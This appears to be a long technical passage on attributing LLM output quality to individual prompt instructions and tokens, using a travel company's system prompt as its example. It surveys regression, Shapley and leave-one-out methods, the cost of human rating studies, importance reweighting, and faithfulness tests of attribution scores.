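Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, score many combinations of prompt components and fit a model to the results:

score = β₀ + Σ βᵢzᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

Here zᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if not, βᵢ is the component's own effect, and βᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. The formula for the company's two instructions, 4 − a + 3b − ab, has this form. C-LIME fits a similar model, but it leaves out the interaction terms and predicts a likelihood or a similarity.

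The demonstration used the query "3+2=" with two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt included or omitted each of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, and used one of eight options for the opening text, including none. This makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The score was the probability of "5" divided by its probability with the query alone. Without interaction terms, the regression explained 72 per cent of the variation for Mistral and 76 per cent for GPT-OSS. Its coefficients had a correlation with Shapley values of 0.97 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS.

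That agreement is a less independent check than it seems. When every combination of components occurs equally often, a component's coefficient in a regression without interaction terms is its average effect across all combinations of the other components. The standard Shapley value weights the same effects differently, but the two averages can differ only when three or more components interact jointly.

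Some coefficients would be hard to guess. "Pretend you're a math expert" sharply lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score, while "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" slightly raised the scores of both models. A lone underscore, one of the opening options, had no clear effect on Mistral's score but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.23, about a tenth of that model's average. The underscores that Hackmann and colleagues used as masks may therefore have had effects of their own.

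This was a toy problem with a known answer, but the regression needs only a score. Lauziere and colleagues suggest LLM judges and user ratings as other ways to get one.

### When components interfere with each other

Wrong examples did less damage together than their separate effects would suggest, so one wrong sum apparently does much of the harm that two would do. Lauziere and colleagues used a selection procedure to find the interactions that mattered, and most of those between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS).

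*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components common in AI agents (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection). On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B with tool use alone scored 0.233 for overlap with the correct answer, averaged over ten runs, while all five components together scored 0.177. Planning had a negative Shapley value. On a mathematics benchmark, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which got 43 per cent correct, compared with 24 per cent for all five components and 22 per cent for tool use alone.

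Liu also fitted regressions to the 32 HotpotQA results. A regression with only separate effects for each component predicted left-out combinations better than one that included all the pairwise interactions (R² of 0.87 against 0.75). Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive, meaning that each component raises or lowers the score by a roughly constant amount. But the pairwise regression had to estimate 16 coefficients from 32 noisy results, so it could have predicted worse even if the interactions were real. A regression that fits well overall can also be wrong about whether to add a particular component. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.07 in the 8B model and raised it by 0.07 in the 70B model, though each of these comparisons came from a single run.

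With Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations all scored within 0.25 percentage points of one another, so current models may be less affected by this kind of interference. This result is little evidence about conflicting instructions, such as "keep replies short" and "work through a concrete example", because no model can fully satisfy both.

For any set of parts S, one can define the interaction as what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller sets inside it:

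I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all sets T within S

For A and B, the interaction is 5 − 3 − 7 + 4 = −1, which is the one point lost when the company used both instructions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such interactions among the words of multiple-choice questions, with the log-odds of the correct answer as the target. They then made trivial changes to the surrounding template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the larger interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

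Part of this instability may come from the formula. For k words it adds and subtracts 2ᵏ values, so small changes in each can produce a large change in the result. Randomness in the replies makes this worse. If every v(T) has a standard error of s, an interaction between two instructions has a standard error of 2s, and one among four has 4s. The company can realistically test pairs of instructions that it already suspects conflict, and it should repeat the test with a slightly reworded prompt.

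### Using a judge to value each source

*MaxShapley*, the study of credit for the sources behind a search answer, uses an LLM judge in two ways. One is in its benchmark method, FullShapley, which follows the rescoring view. FullShapley generates a new answer from every subset of the sources, has the judge score each answer, and calculates exact Shapley values from the scores. The main tests use six sources per query, so FullShapley needs 64 answers for each query.

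The judge was sensitive to wording. Two answers that a person would consider equivalent received mean scores of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs at temperature zero, while the scores for identical inputs hardly varied. Grading the same reply several times would not reveal this problem. The money is better spent on grading more replies, so that differences in wording average out.

In the study's own method, the judge splits the existing answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, so the method doesn't generate any new answers. For each point, the method takes the highest support score among a set of sources. The set's value is the weighted sum of these scores. Suppose two sources support the same point at 0.9 and 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally, and the better source gets the remaining 0.3, so the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. Leave-one-out would give them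 0.3 and zero, which undervalues both. On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require combining two facts, this method agreed well with human labels of which sources were relevant and used 5.4 per cent as many tokens as FullShapley.

It saves so much because the support scores measure whether a source contains what the answer says, not what the generator would have written without that source. A source can't get a negative value even if it misled the generator, because adding a source never lowers the best available support. The instruction "Keep replies short" supports no key point, so it would get a value of zero. The company therefore still has to generate new replies to value a system prompt.

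### How many replies 20 instructions need

Suppose the company's full system prompt has 20 instructions, and the company wants to estimate the effect of each with a standard error of 0.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grades from one prompt. If σ is 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.3 points.

Leave-one-out needs 21 versions of the prompt with 50 replies each, or 1,050 replies in total. Every comparison uses the full prompt, so another 150 replies to that version would reduce all 20 standard errors to 0.16σ.

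Sampled Shapley values need not take more replies. The company picks a random order, adds the instructions one at a time, and generates one reply at each of the 21 steps, from the empty prompt to the full one. This gives one noisy estimate for every instruction. Fifty orders again take 1,050 replies, and the standard error is again 0.2σ if an instruction's effect doesn't depend on which others are present. Interactions increase the error. New orders are a better use of extra replies than repeating each step, because they average out both the interactions and the randomness in the replies. Generating 50 replies at every step of all 50 orders would take 52,500.

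The exact Shapley value uses all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the prompt. With one reply to each version, the standard error would be about 0.1σ. If there are no interactions, 200 sampled orders could give the same standard error with 4,200 replies.

A regression needs the fewest replies, because each one carries information about all 20 instructions. With 100 well-balanced prompts, each containing about half of the instructions, and one reply to each, the standard error is 2σ/√100 = 0.2σ. Interactions increase the error here too, and in a sample this small they can also distort the coefficients. The results describe prompts with half the instructions missing, which may behave quite differently from the prompt that customers use.

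| Method | Versions of the prompt | Replies | Standard error without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 100 | 100 | 0.2σ |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 1,050 | 0.2σ |
| Sampled Shapley, 50 orders | up to 892 | 1,050 | 0.2σ |
| Exact Shapley | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.1σ |

The computation adds up quickly when each reply is a long agent task. For a skill file with 50 entries, Li and colleagues calculate that ten orders on 40 tasks would take 40,800 runs, because they test every partial document with both deletion and padding. They reduce this number by testing each order on only eight tasks and stopping early once a partial document scores about as well as the full one. At the early-stopping rate they observed, their formula gives about 1,900 runs.

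Leave-one-out measures the right quantity for deciding which instructions to delete, and most companies can afford to generate 1,050 short replies. But even if none of the 20 instructions had any effect, on average one would appear to have an effect at the usual 5 per cent level. The company should therefore confirm any surprising result with a fresh batch of replies. It should also test similar instructions by removing them together.

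## Using human judgments of the outputs

Suppose the travel company's grader takes off a point whenever a reply opens with "What a wonderful question!", but customers like that opening. If the company deletes "be friendly" to raise the grade, it makes its service worse.

The best argument for using human judgments is that advice is useful if it helps the people who receive it, and a style is pleasant if readers find it so. There is no further fact that a reward model could measure more accurately than they can. A metric is a cheaper substitute for human ratings. People check it against those ratings, and when the two differ on style, the metric is wrong.

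The argument for using human judgments is weaker when readers can't check what matters in an output. Many customers would give a high rating to a reply that promises a refund the company will never pay. The company could ask customers whether the reply was helpful and ask staff who know the policy whether it was accurate, then compute token importance for each rating separately.

### Ratings, comparisons and marks

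The most direct design is leave-one-out with human raters. The company shuffles the replies from the full and reduced prompts, and the raters score them without knowing which prompt produced each one. These raters judge the replies themselves, whereas the participants in MExGen's user study judged explanations.

Raters may score more carefully if they look for faults first. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had translators and bilingual speakers mark each error in a translation as minor or major, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The scores of two separate groups had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups using MQM, the more detailed error scheme. This comparison is not quite fair, because the two MQM groups used different software. The new method was also faster, taking 34 seconds per passage compared with 49 for MQM. When the same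 people repeated the work two months later, the new method was more consistent on one measure and less consistent on another.

In a blind comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same question, one from the full prompt and one from the same prompt with one instruction removed, and picks the better one. If raters pick the full prompt's reply 60 per cent of the time, the instruction's effect on the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use is the log-odds of that preference, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

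In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested side-by-side judgments with professional translators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time (MQM) and 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side. For Chinese to English, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.25. Picking the better translation without marking errors gave 0.24 for both language pairs, at about two-thirds of the cost of MQM.

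Song and colleagues found that people comparing outputs side by side notice subtle errors that they overlook when judging one at a time. A customer sees only one reply, so the company could end up fixing differences that no customer would notice if it relies on comparisons.

Raters can also mark the words that raised or lowered their rating. If 1 of 10 raters marks the opening as good and 6 mark it as bad, its score is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. This score reflects people's reasons for judging the response, but it doesn't measure which words of the prompt caused the response. The generator might open with "What a wonderful question!" even if the prompt didn't say "be friendly". Raters also can't mark things that aren't in the response, such as a missing example or a refund promise that an instruction prevented. To find the cause, the company still has to change the prompt, or attribute the probability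 of the marked sentence to the prompt's words.

The marks can also omit some of the reasons for a score. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86 per cent of the time, but marked the damage only 56 per cent of the time.

### What it costs to test 20 instructions

Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation σ of 1, and that the company wants to detect an effect δ of 0.3. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for the number of ratings per condition:

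n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect a real effect of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The formula then gives 2 × 2.8² / 0.09, or about 175 ratings per condition. Twenty altered prompts and the original make 21 conditions, so the company needs 3,675 ratings. Detecting an effect half as large, 0.15, would require four times as many.

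Running 20 tests raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent significance level by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the total to 6,972 ratings.

The cost depends on who rates the replies. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid workers $1.65 to mark the errors in a short answer, which took about six minutes. At that rate, 3,675 replies would take 368 hours and cost about $6,100. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, paid professional copy-editors $35 to $45 an hour, and they took four to seven minutes to annotate passages averaging 55 words. At those rates, the same number of replies would cost between $8,600 and $19,300. Giving an overall rating without marks should take less time, but the company's replies are longer than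 55 words, which would add time.

A much smaller study would not be worth the savings. With 50 ratings per condition, the company would have only a 32 per cent chance of detecting the effect of 0.3. An estimate would also have to exceed 0.39 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by at least 30 per cent. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that human evaluations of summaries typically used 50 to 100 examples, and that 100 examples gave only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting small differences between systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that larger studies in a sample of human evaluations from a 2019 conference tended to report slightly smaller effects, as expected if small studies get published mainly when they overestimate.

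There are several ways to lower the bill:

| Design | Ratings |
|---|---|
| One instruction at a time | 3,675 |
| The same, with extra ratings for the original prompt | 2,618 |
| One at a time, using the same questions for every prompt | 1,848 |
| Five groups of four instructions, using the same questions | 528 |
| All 20 instructions varied at once | 350 |

These figures are not corrected for multiple comparisons. In the second row, the original prompt gets 478 ratings and each altered prompt gets 107, because every comparison uses the original. The third and fourth rows assume that differences between questions account for half of the variance in ratings. Using the same questions for every prompt removes that half from each comparison, so 88 ratings per prompt are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons like these, which also covers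 sampling several answers per question.

Grouping can require even fewer judgments than the table shows, because the combined effect of four instructions may be larger than 0.3. But "be friendly" and "never promise a refund" could cancel each other out if they are in the same group. After testing the groups, the company can split those that had a clear effect, and perhaps any in which it suspects a conflict.

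The last row is the earlier regression design, with people's ratings in place of automatic scores. Medical researchers use the same idea. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a planned trial of five components of a programme with 512 people. Testing the components in separate experiments would need 2,560. The paired design is still safer if the company wants to know what happens when it deletes one instruction from the full prompt.

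These totals assume that each rating is of a different reply. Suppose the company instead generates only 35 replies per prompt and gets five ratings for each. If half of the variance comes from differences between replies, these 175 ratings are only as informative as 58 ratings of separate replies. Since new replies cost almost nothing, the company should normally get one rating per reply. For comparisons between AI models, though, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible on the same budget, so the best balance between more replies and more ratings of each may depend on the metric.

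### When raters disagree

Some raters are stricter than others. Kocmi and colleagues had a group of professionals mark translation errors under MQM. This group marked 0.53 errors per passage, while another group had marked 3.37 in the same translations for the WMT competition. If one of these groups rated replies to the original prompt and the other rated replies to the altered ones, the difference in strictness would outweigh any effect of the prompt. Each rater should therefore see replies from all the prompts in equal proportions.

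When a few people each give many ratings, their habits affect all the results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated tests with and without tracking each rater's behaviour across items. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation included that behaviour.

Raters can also disagree because their preferences differ. If half of the customers like the friendly opening and the other half dislike it just as much, the effects cancel in the mean, as they can across questions. Collecting more ratings won't reveal them. The company could compare groups, such as business and holiday travellers, but detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effects in two equally sized groups takes about 700 ratings per condition, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size.

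### Reusing ratings for an altered prompt

If the company has the generator's weights, it can calculate how likely an altered prompt x′ would have been to produce each reply that people have already rated. It can then estimate the mean rating under x′ without collecting any new ratings, because

V(x′) = Σ P(y | x′) · M(y) = Σ P(y | x) · w(y) · M(y), where w(y) = P(y | x′) / P(y | x)

Here M(y) is a person's rating and both sums run over all possible replies. The right-hand side is an average over replies from the original prompt, with each rating multiplied by a weight w. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In practice, one usually divides by the sum of the weights:

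V(x′) ≈ Σ wᵢM(yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Suppose four replies have ratings of 4, 6, 7 and 7, for a mean of 6. Deleting the instruction "be friendly" makes the first two less likely and the others more likely, with weights of 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.8. The weighted mean is 26.9/4, or about 6.7, so the deletion should raise the mean rating by about 0.7.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the replies with the largest weights. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

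n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 4² / (0.04 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 3.24) ≈ 2.8

The four ratings are therefore worth about 2.8 ratings of new replies from the altered prompt.

The method fails for long replies because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the altered prompt makes every token of one reply 5 per cent more likely and every token of another 5 per cent less likely. The first reply gets about 7 times the weight of the second if both have 20 tokens, and about 490 million times the weight if both have 200. At that length, a single reply almost entirely determines the estimate.

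*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the required sample size is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over replies from the altered prompt. D adds up over the tokens, so if each token contributes 0.05 on average, D is 1 for a 20-token reply and 10 for a 200-token reply. The required sample then grows from about 3 ratings to about 22,000, compared with the 3,675 ratings needed to rate new replies for every prompt.

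A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. As before, suppose that one reply in 1,000 promises a refund under the original prompt, and that 40 per cent would do so without "never promise a refund". Each promise gets a weight of 400 and every other reply a weight of 0.6. But a set of 175 rated replies has an 84 per cent chance of containing no promise. All the weights are then 0.6, the effective sample size is the maximum of 175, and the instruction appears to have no effect. The only warning is that the weights average 0.6 when they should average about 1.

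Researchers have used this kind of reweighting to avoid collecting new human feedback. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's rankings of one model's responses to estimate how well another model would match their preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights old comparisons to keep a reward model accurate as the generator changes during training. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) uses logged user feedback to learn how to choose prompts, and applies the weights to the generated sentences instead of the prompts. None of the three divides a rating among the words of a prompt.

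The company could still use reweighting for short pieces of text. If people rate only the opening sentence, the later tokens drop out of the formula, so the weight depends only on the ratio for that sentence.

### How well people agree on marked spans

Most of the evidence on marked spans comes from translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how often two people's error marks overlapped, counting even a single shared character as a match. The F1 score, which is 1 if every mark has a match and 0 if none does, was 0.51 for MQM marks from 2023 and 0.45 for the simpler scheme of Kocmi and colleagues in 2025. In the 2023 data, people agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33). Marks are therefore likely to be least reliable when all the replies are fairly good, which is probably the company's situation.

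Raters disagree partly because they overlook errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise existing error marks without telling them who had made the marks. When the marks were their own, the translators deleted about 10 per cent of them and added 30 to 41 per cent more. An unmarked sentence is therefore weak evidence that the reader had no objection to it. Revision also increased agreement between independent raters, although it remained low.

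Annotators tend to agree more when they judge larger units of text. In the study by Wu, Hu and colleagues, workers marked irrelevant, false or missing information in answers from a small language model. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. The researchers trained separate reward models on these judgments and used them to train a generator. For comparison, they trained another generator on ordinary preferences between whole answers.

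People then compared the two generators' answers to 200 questions. They judged the answers from the generator trained on marks more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. They rated its answers better overall in 30.5 per cent of cases and worse in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The difference in overall quality is small enough that it could easily be chance.

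In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read pairs of long responses from Llama-3.1-8B, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better response. They highlighted an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and 0.5 liked ones. They agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators did not have to mark everything, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with another annotator's criticism of it.

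Shaib and colleagues found the reverse when three copy-editors marked signs of "slop", or low-quality AI writing, in news articles and short answers. In the articles, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages they marked overlapped with another editor's, depending on the pair. But across all the texts, they agreed little better than chance on whether a text was slop overall. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, and people who mark a lot of text will often overlap whatever their reasons, so the figures can't show that these editors agreed more than CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did.

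CH-Wang and colleagues also had the model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained only on the annotators' choices between whole responses. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 73 per cent of direct comparisons with that model. But the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The study also did not test rewriting without human marks, so some of the gain may have come from letting the model revise its work.

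Highlighting increased the time needed to annotate a pair by only 9 per cent, from 419 seconds to 455. The company could use the highlights to see which sentences people object to and to choose which instructions to test first.

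## Whether the importance scores predict what happens when words are removed

Gradients would also help the company choose which instructions to test, and they take much less work than human highlights or repeated deletions. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token in turn inside the model and reruns the model each time, took 45.2 seconds.

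People who use gradients defend them as an approximation to removal that takes less compute. People who use perturbation reply that only actually removing words shows the effect of removal, because a gradient can be far from that effect, as it was for the reply in which two sentences each answered the customer's question.

Researchers test importance scores for faithfulness, which is how well the scores predict what happens to the target when the text changes. They use this test because there is no list of the truly important tokens to compare the scores against.

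### Deletion and retention curves

The tests of MExGen used a deletion curve, which tracks the target as the tester deletes parts in order of importance. If it plots the target itself, a good ranking makes the curve fall early and leaves a small area under it. A retention curve starts from the empty text and adds the most important parts first, so a good ranking makes the target rise early.

Many studies report one point from each curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target after deleting the top parts, such as the top 20 per cent of tokens, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain, and should be small.

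Suppose a reply has three sentences. P and Q each answer the question, and R warns about a fee. The grader gives 2 points to an empty reply, adds 4 if at least one sentence answers the question, and adds 1 for the warning. Leave-one-out scores P and Q at 0 and R at 1, so it ranks R first. The Shapley values for P, Q and R are 2, 2 and 1, so they rank R last.

| Sentences deleted or kept | Deletion, leave-one-out order | Deletion, Shapley order | Retention, leave-one-out order | Retention, Shapley order |
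|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Leave-one-out looks better when the tester deletes one sentence, but the Shapley order looks better when the tester deletes two. The ranking also changes on the retention curves, where the Shapley order is ahead at one sentence and leave-one-out is ahead at two. A result at a single cut-off is therefore weak evidence about which method is more faithful in general.

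These curves also test only the order of the scores. To test their size, one can compare each score with the measured effect of deleting the corresponding part of the text. Checking only the sum of the scores is not enough because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, some methods pass that check by design.

Any deletion test needs a comparison with random deletions, since removing almost anything damages a text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared each selection of important parts with random selections of the same size. In one case, the selected reasoning steps of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat only 19 per cent of the random selections. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the usual test and the comparison with random selections disagreed 53 times. In 49 of those cases, only the usual test gave a positive result.

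### Fixed text or fresh replies

The test also has to remove words from the same text that the importance scores cover. To test scores for the words of a reply, the company grades the shortened reply, and to test scores for the words of a prompt, it grades new replies to the shortened prompt.

A method can correctly predict how the grade changes when words are removed from a fixed reply but fail to predict the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose a reward-model gradient correctly predicts that the grade will rise by one point if "What a wonderful question!" is removed from the reply. The company concludes that the instruction "be friendly" lowers the grade by a point and deletes it from the prompt, but the new replies open with "Great question!" and get the same grades as before.

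Nguyen gives a rule that avoids this confusion. The test should change only the parts that could receive importance, hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed, and measure the same target. If the target was the log-probability of a particular reply, the tester must rescore that reply under the shortened prompt. By the same rule, testing importance scores for a mean grade requires generating new replies to the shortened prompt.

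Published tests measure the effect of removing text in different ways. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures how the probability of the original output falls as parts of the prompt are removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead generates new text twice, once from only the selected prompt sentences and once from the prompt without them. A classifier then estimates how strongly each new text entails the original sentence, and the difference between the two results is the "faithfulness gap". Because this test measures whether the meaning is preserved, it would miss an instruction that made the replies ruder without changing their content.

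### ReAGent and Noiser

Complete deletion treats every selected token alike, whatever its score. A softer test uses scores sᵢ between 0 and 1 as probabilities. It keeps the embedding of token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. To test removal, it keeps the embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ instead.

For generated text, Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, measured the damage with the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, p and q:

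H = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√p(v) − √q(v))² ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are then

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(keeping important tokens)) / H₀

Soft-NC = H(removing important tokens) / H₀

Soft-NS is a version of sufficiency and Soft-NC a version of comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Zhao and Shan used these measures to test their own removal method, ReAGent. It picks 30 per cent of the tokens at random and replaces them with words that another language model, RoBERTa, predicts from the surrounding text. If the probability of the next token falls, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. ReAGent repeats these steps until replacing the least important 70 per cent of the prompt still leaves the original next token among the model's top three predictions.

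The ReAGent paper compared ReAGent with seven other methods on three tasks, using six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. It reported the logarithm of each method's score divided by the score for random importance, so zero means no better than random. ReAGent had the highest score in 17 of 18 averages over tasks or models. On a task with questions about short stories, six of the seven other methods had a negative average for Soft-NS, which means they did worse than random. These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

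In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used the same measures to evaluate a method that disturbs tokens without removing them. Noiser adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and searches for the largest amount it can add before the model's prediction changes. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn. A token's importance is the resulting fall in the probability of the original prediction.

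Across six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, Noiser had the highest average score on all three tasks. On the most open-ended task, continuing Wikipedia-style descriptions, it scored 5.58, compared with 3.67 for leave-one-out and 2.04 for gradient times input. But gradient times input beat leave-one-out at completing factual sentences, by 0.59 to 0.46, so the results do not consistently favour removal over gradients.

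The same researchers got a different winner, leave-one-out, in another test. They gave a larger Llama model the half of the words with the highest importance scores and asked it to guess the original prediction. It guessed correctly for 51 per cent of the examples with leave-one-out's words and 45 per cent with Noiser's. This "answerability" test measures whether the words are informative to another model, which may use them differently from the generator.

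### Controlling how much text remains

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are flawed because a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so it can do better on Soft-NS without being better at identifying important words. When Huang and Chan applied the measures to film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while gradient times input kept 19. They found that the random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than that of any established method they tested.

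Their solution, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, makes every method keep the same expected share π of the words. They raise each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average of sᵢ^α equals π.

For example, suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, while another gives 0.81, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09. The rankings are identical, but the first set keeps 2.4 words on average and the second only 1.62. With π = 0.6, α is 1 for the first set and ½ for the second, so both sets become 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the methods get the same result.

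Huang and Chan repeated this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under each curve. They used a Llama and a Mistral model on three classification tasks and two tasks with open-ended text. No method was clearly best on π-Soft-NS. The averages, excluding ReAGent and the random scores, ranged from 0.487 to 0.505 for one model and from 0.454 to 0.467 for the other. ReAGent came last for both models among the methods other than random scoring, although Huang and Chan ran it with fewer steps than its developers had, to save time.

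Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients and attention. It had the best average π-Soft-NC for both models. For one of them, it would come fourth if the average left out a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets.

The open-ended tasks are more relevant to the travel company. Averaged over those two tasks, Value Zeroing had the highest π-Soft-NC for both models, at 0.77 and 0.70, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for random scores. Gradient times input was above random for one model, at 0.74, and below it for the other, at 0.55. This is some evidence that Value Zeroing's scores predict what happens when words are removed, but the test may favor Value Zeroing because it sets embeddings to zero, which is similar to how Value Zeroing computes its scores.

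Huang and Chan also found that the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the results do not support using these scores to pick out a few decisive words.

### A test where the relevant text is known

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built prompts in which they knew which parts should matter. They hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long passage about other things, then asked Llama-2-7B for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed importance scores for the word "Yin". They then measured the hit ratio, which is the share of total importance that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

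Even in short contexts, the methods assigned over half of the importance to irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several performed close to giving every token the same score, and at 10,000 tokens over 90 per cent of the importance went to irrelevant text. Much of this was punctuation and common words such as "the". The methods included gradients, a Shapley method and AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, so methods from both sides of the dispute did badly.

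But the hit ratio exaggerates the problem in long prompts. Suppose each of 100 relevant tokens gets a score of 1 and each irrelevant token gets 0.05. The ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio is 83 per cent with 400 irrelevant tokens, 33 per cent with 4,000, and 17 per cent with 10,000. The scores would badly mislead someone who adds them up over a long passage, but someone looking for the hidden sentence needs only the ranking.

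The test also uses a single-word answer that the model can copy from the prompt. A grade for three paragraphs of advice may depend a little on many instructions, so there is no equivalent list of irrelevant words to check the importance scores against.

### Deleted text is unlike the training data

When a tester deletes half of a sentence, the model receives text of a kind that was rare in its training data. If the score then drops sharply, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the loss of those words.

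An alternative to deleting words is to replace them. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two approaches on seven models and four English classification tasks. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest importance and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They then calculated a win rate, which is the percentage of random selections of the same size that the chosen tokens beat.

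Whether tokens were deleted or replaced could change which method scored better. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86 per cent with deletion and 43 per cent with replacement, while gradients had about 84 per cent with both. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, the selected tokens did worse than random under deletion, and most of these cases involved gradients.

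Replacing words instead of removing them can still produce unnatural text. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". ReAGent's replacements read more naturally because RoBERTa predicts them from the context. But when Zhao and Shan tried random words instead, the Soft-NC scores were higher on all six models. Soft-NC damages the text by setting embeddings to zero, so a method that avoids unnatural text may not score higher for it.

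Another reply is to change the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varied from none to all during training, so a missing token is a normal input. The paper divides faithfulness into agreement and validity. Agreement requires the importance scores to predict the measured effect of a change, which gradients can fail to do. Validity requires the change to be one that training prepared the model for, which may not be true of ordinary removal.

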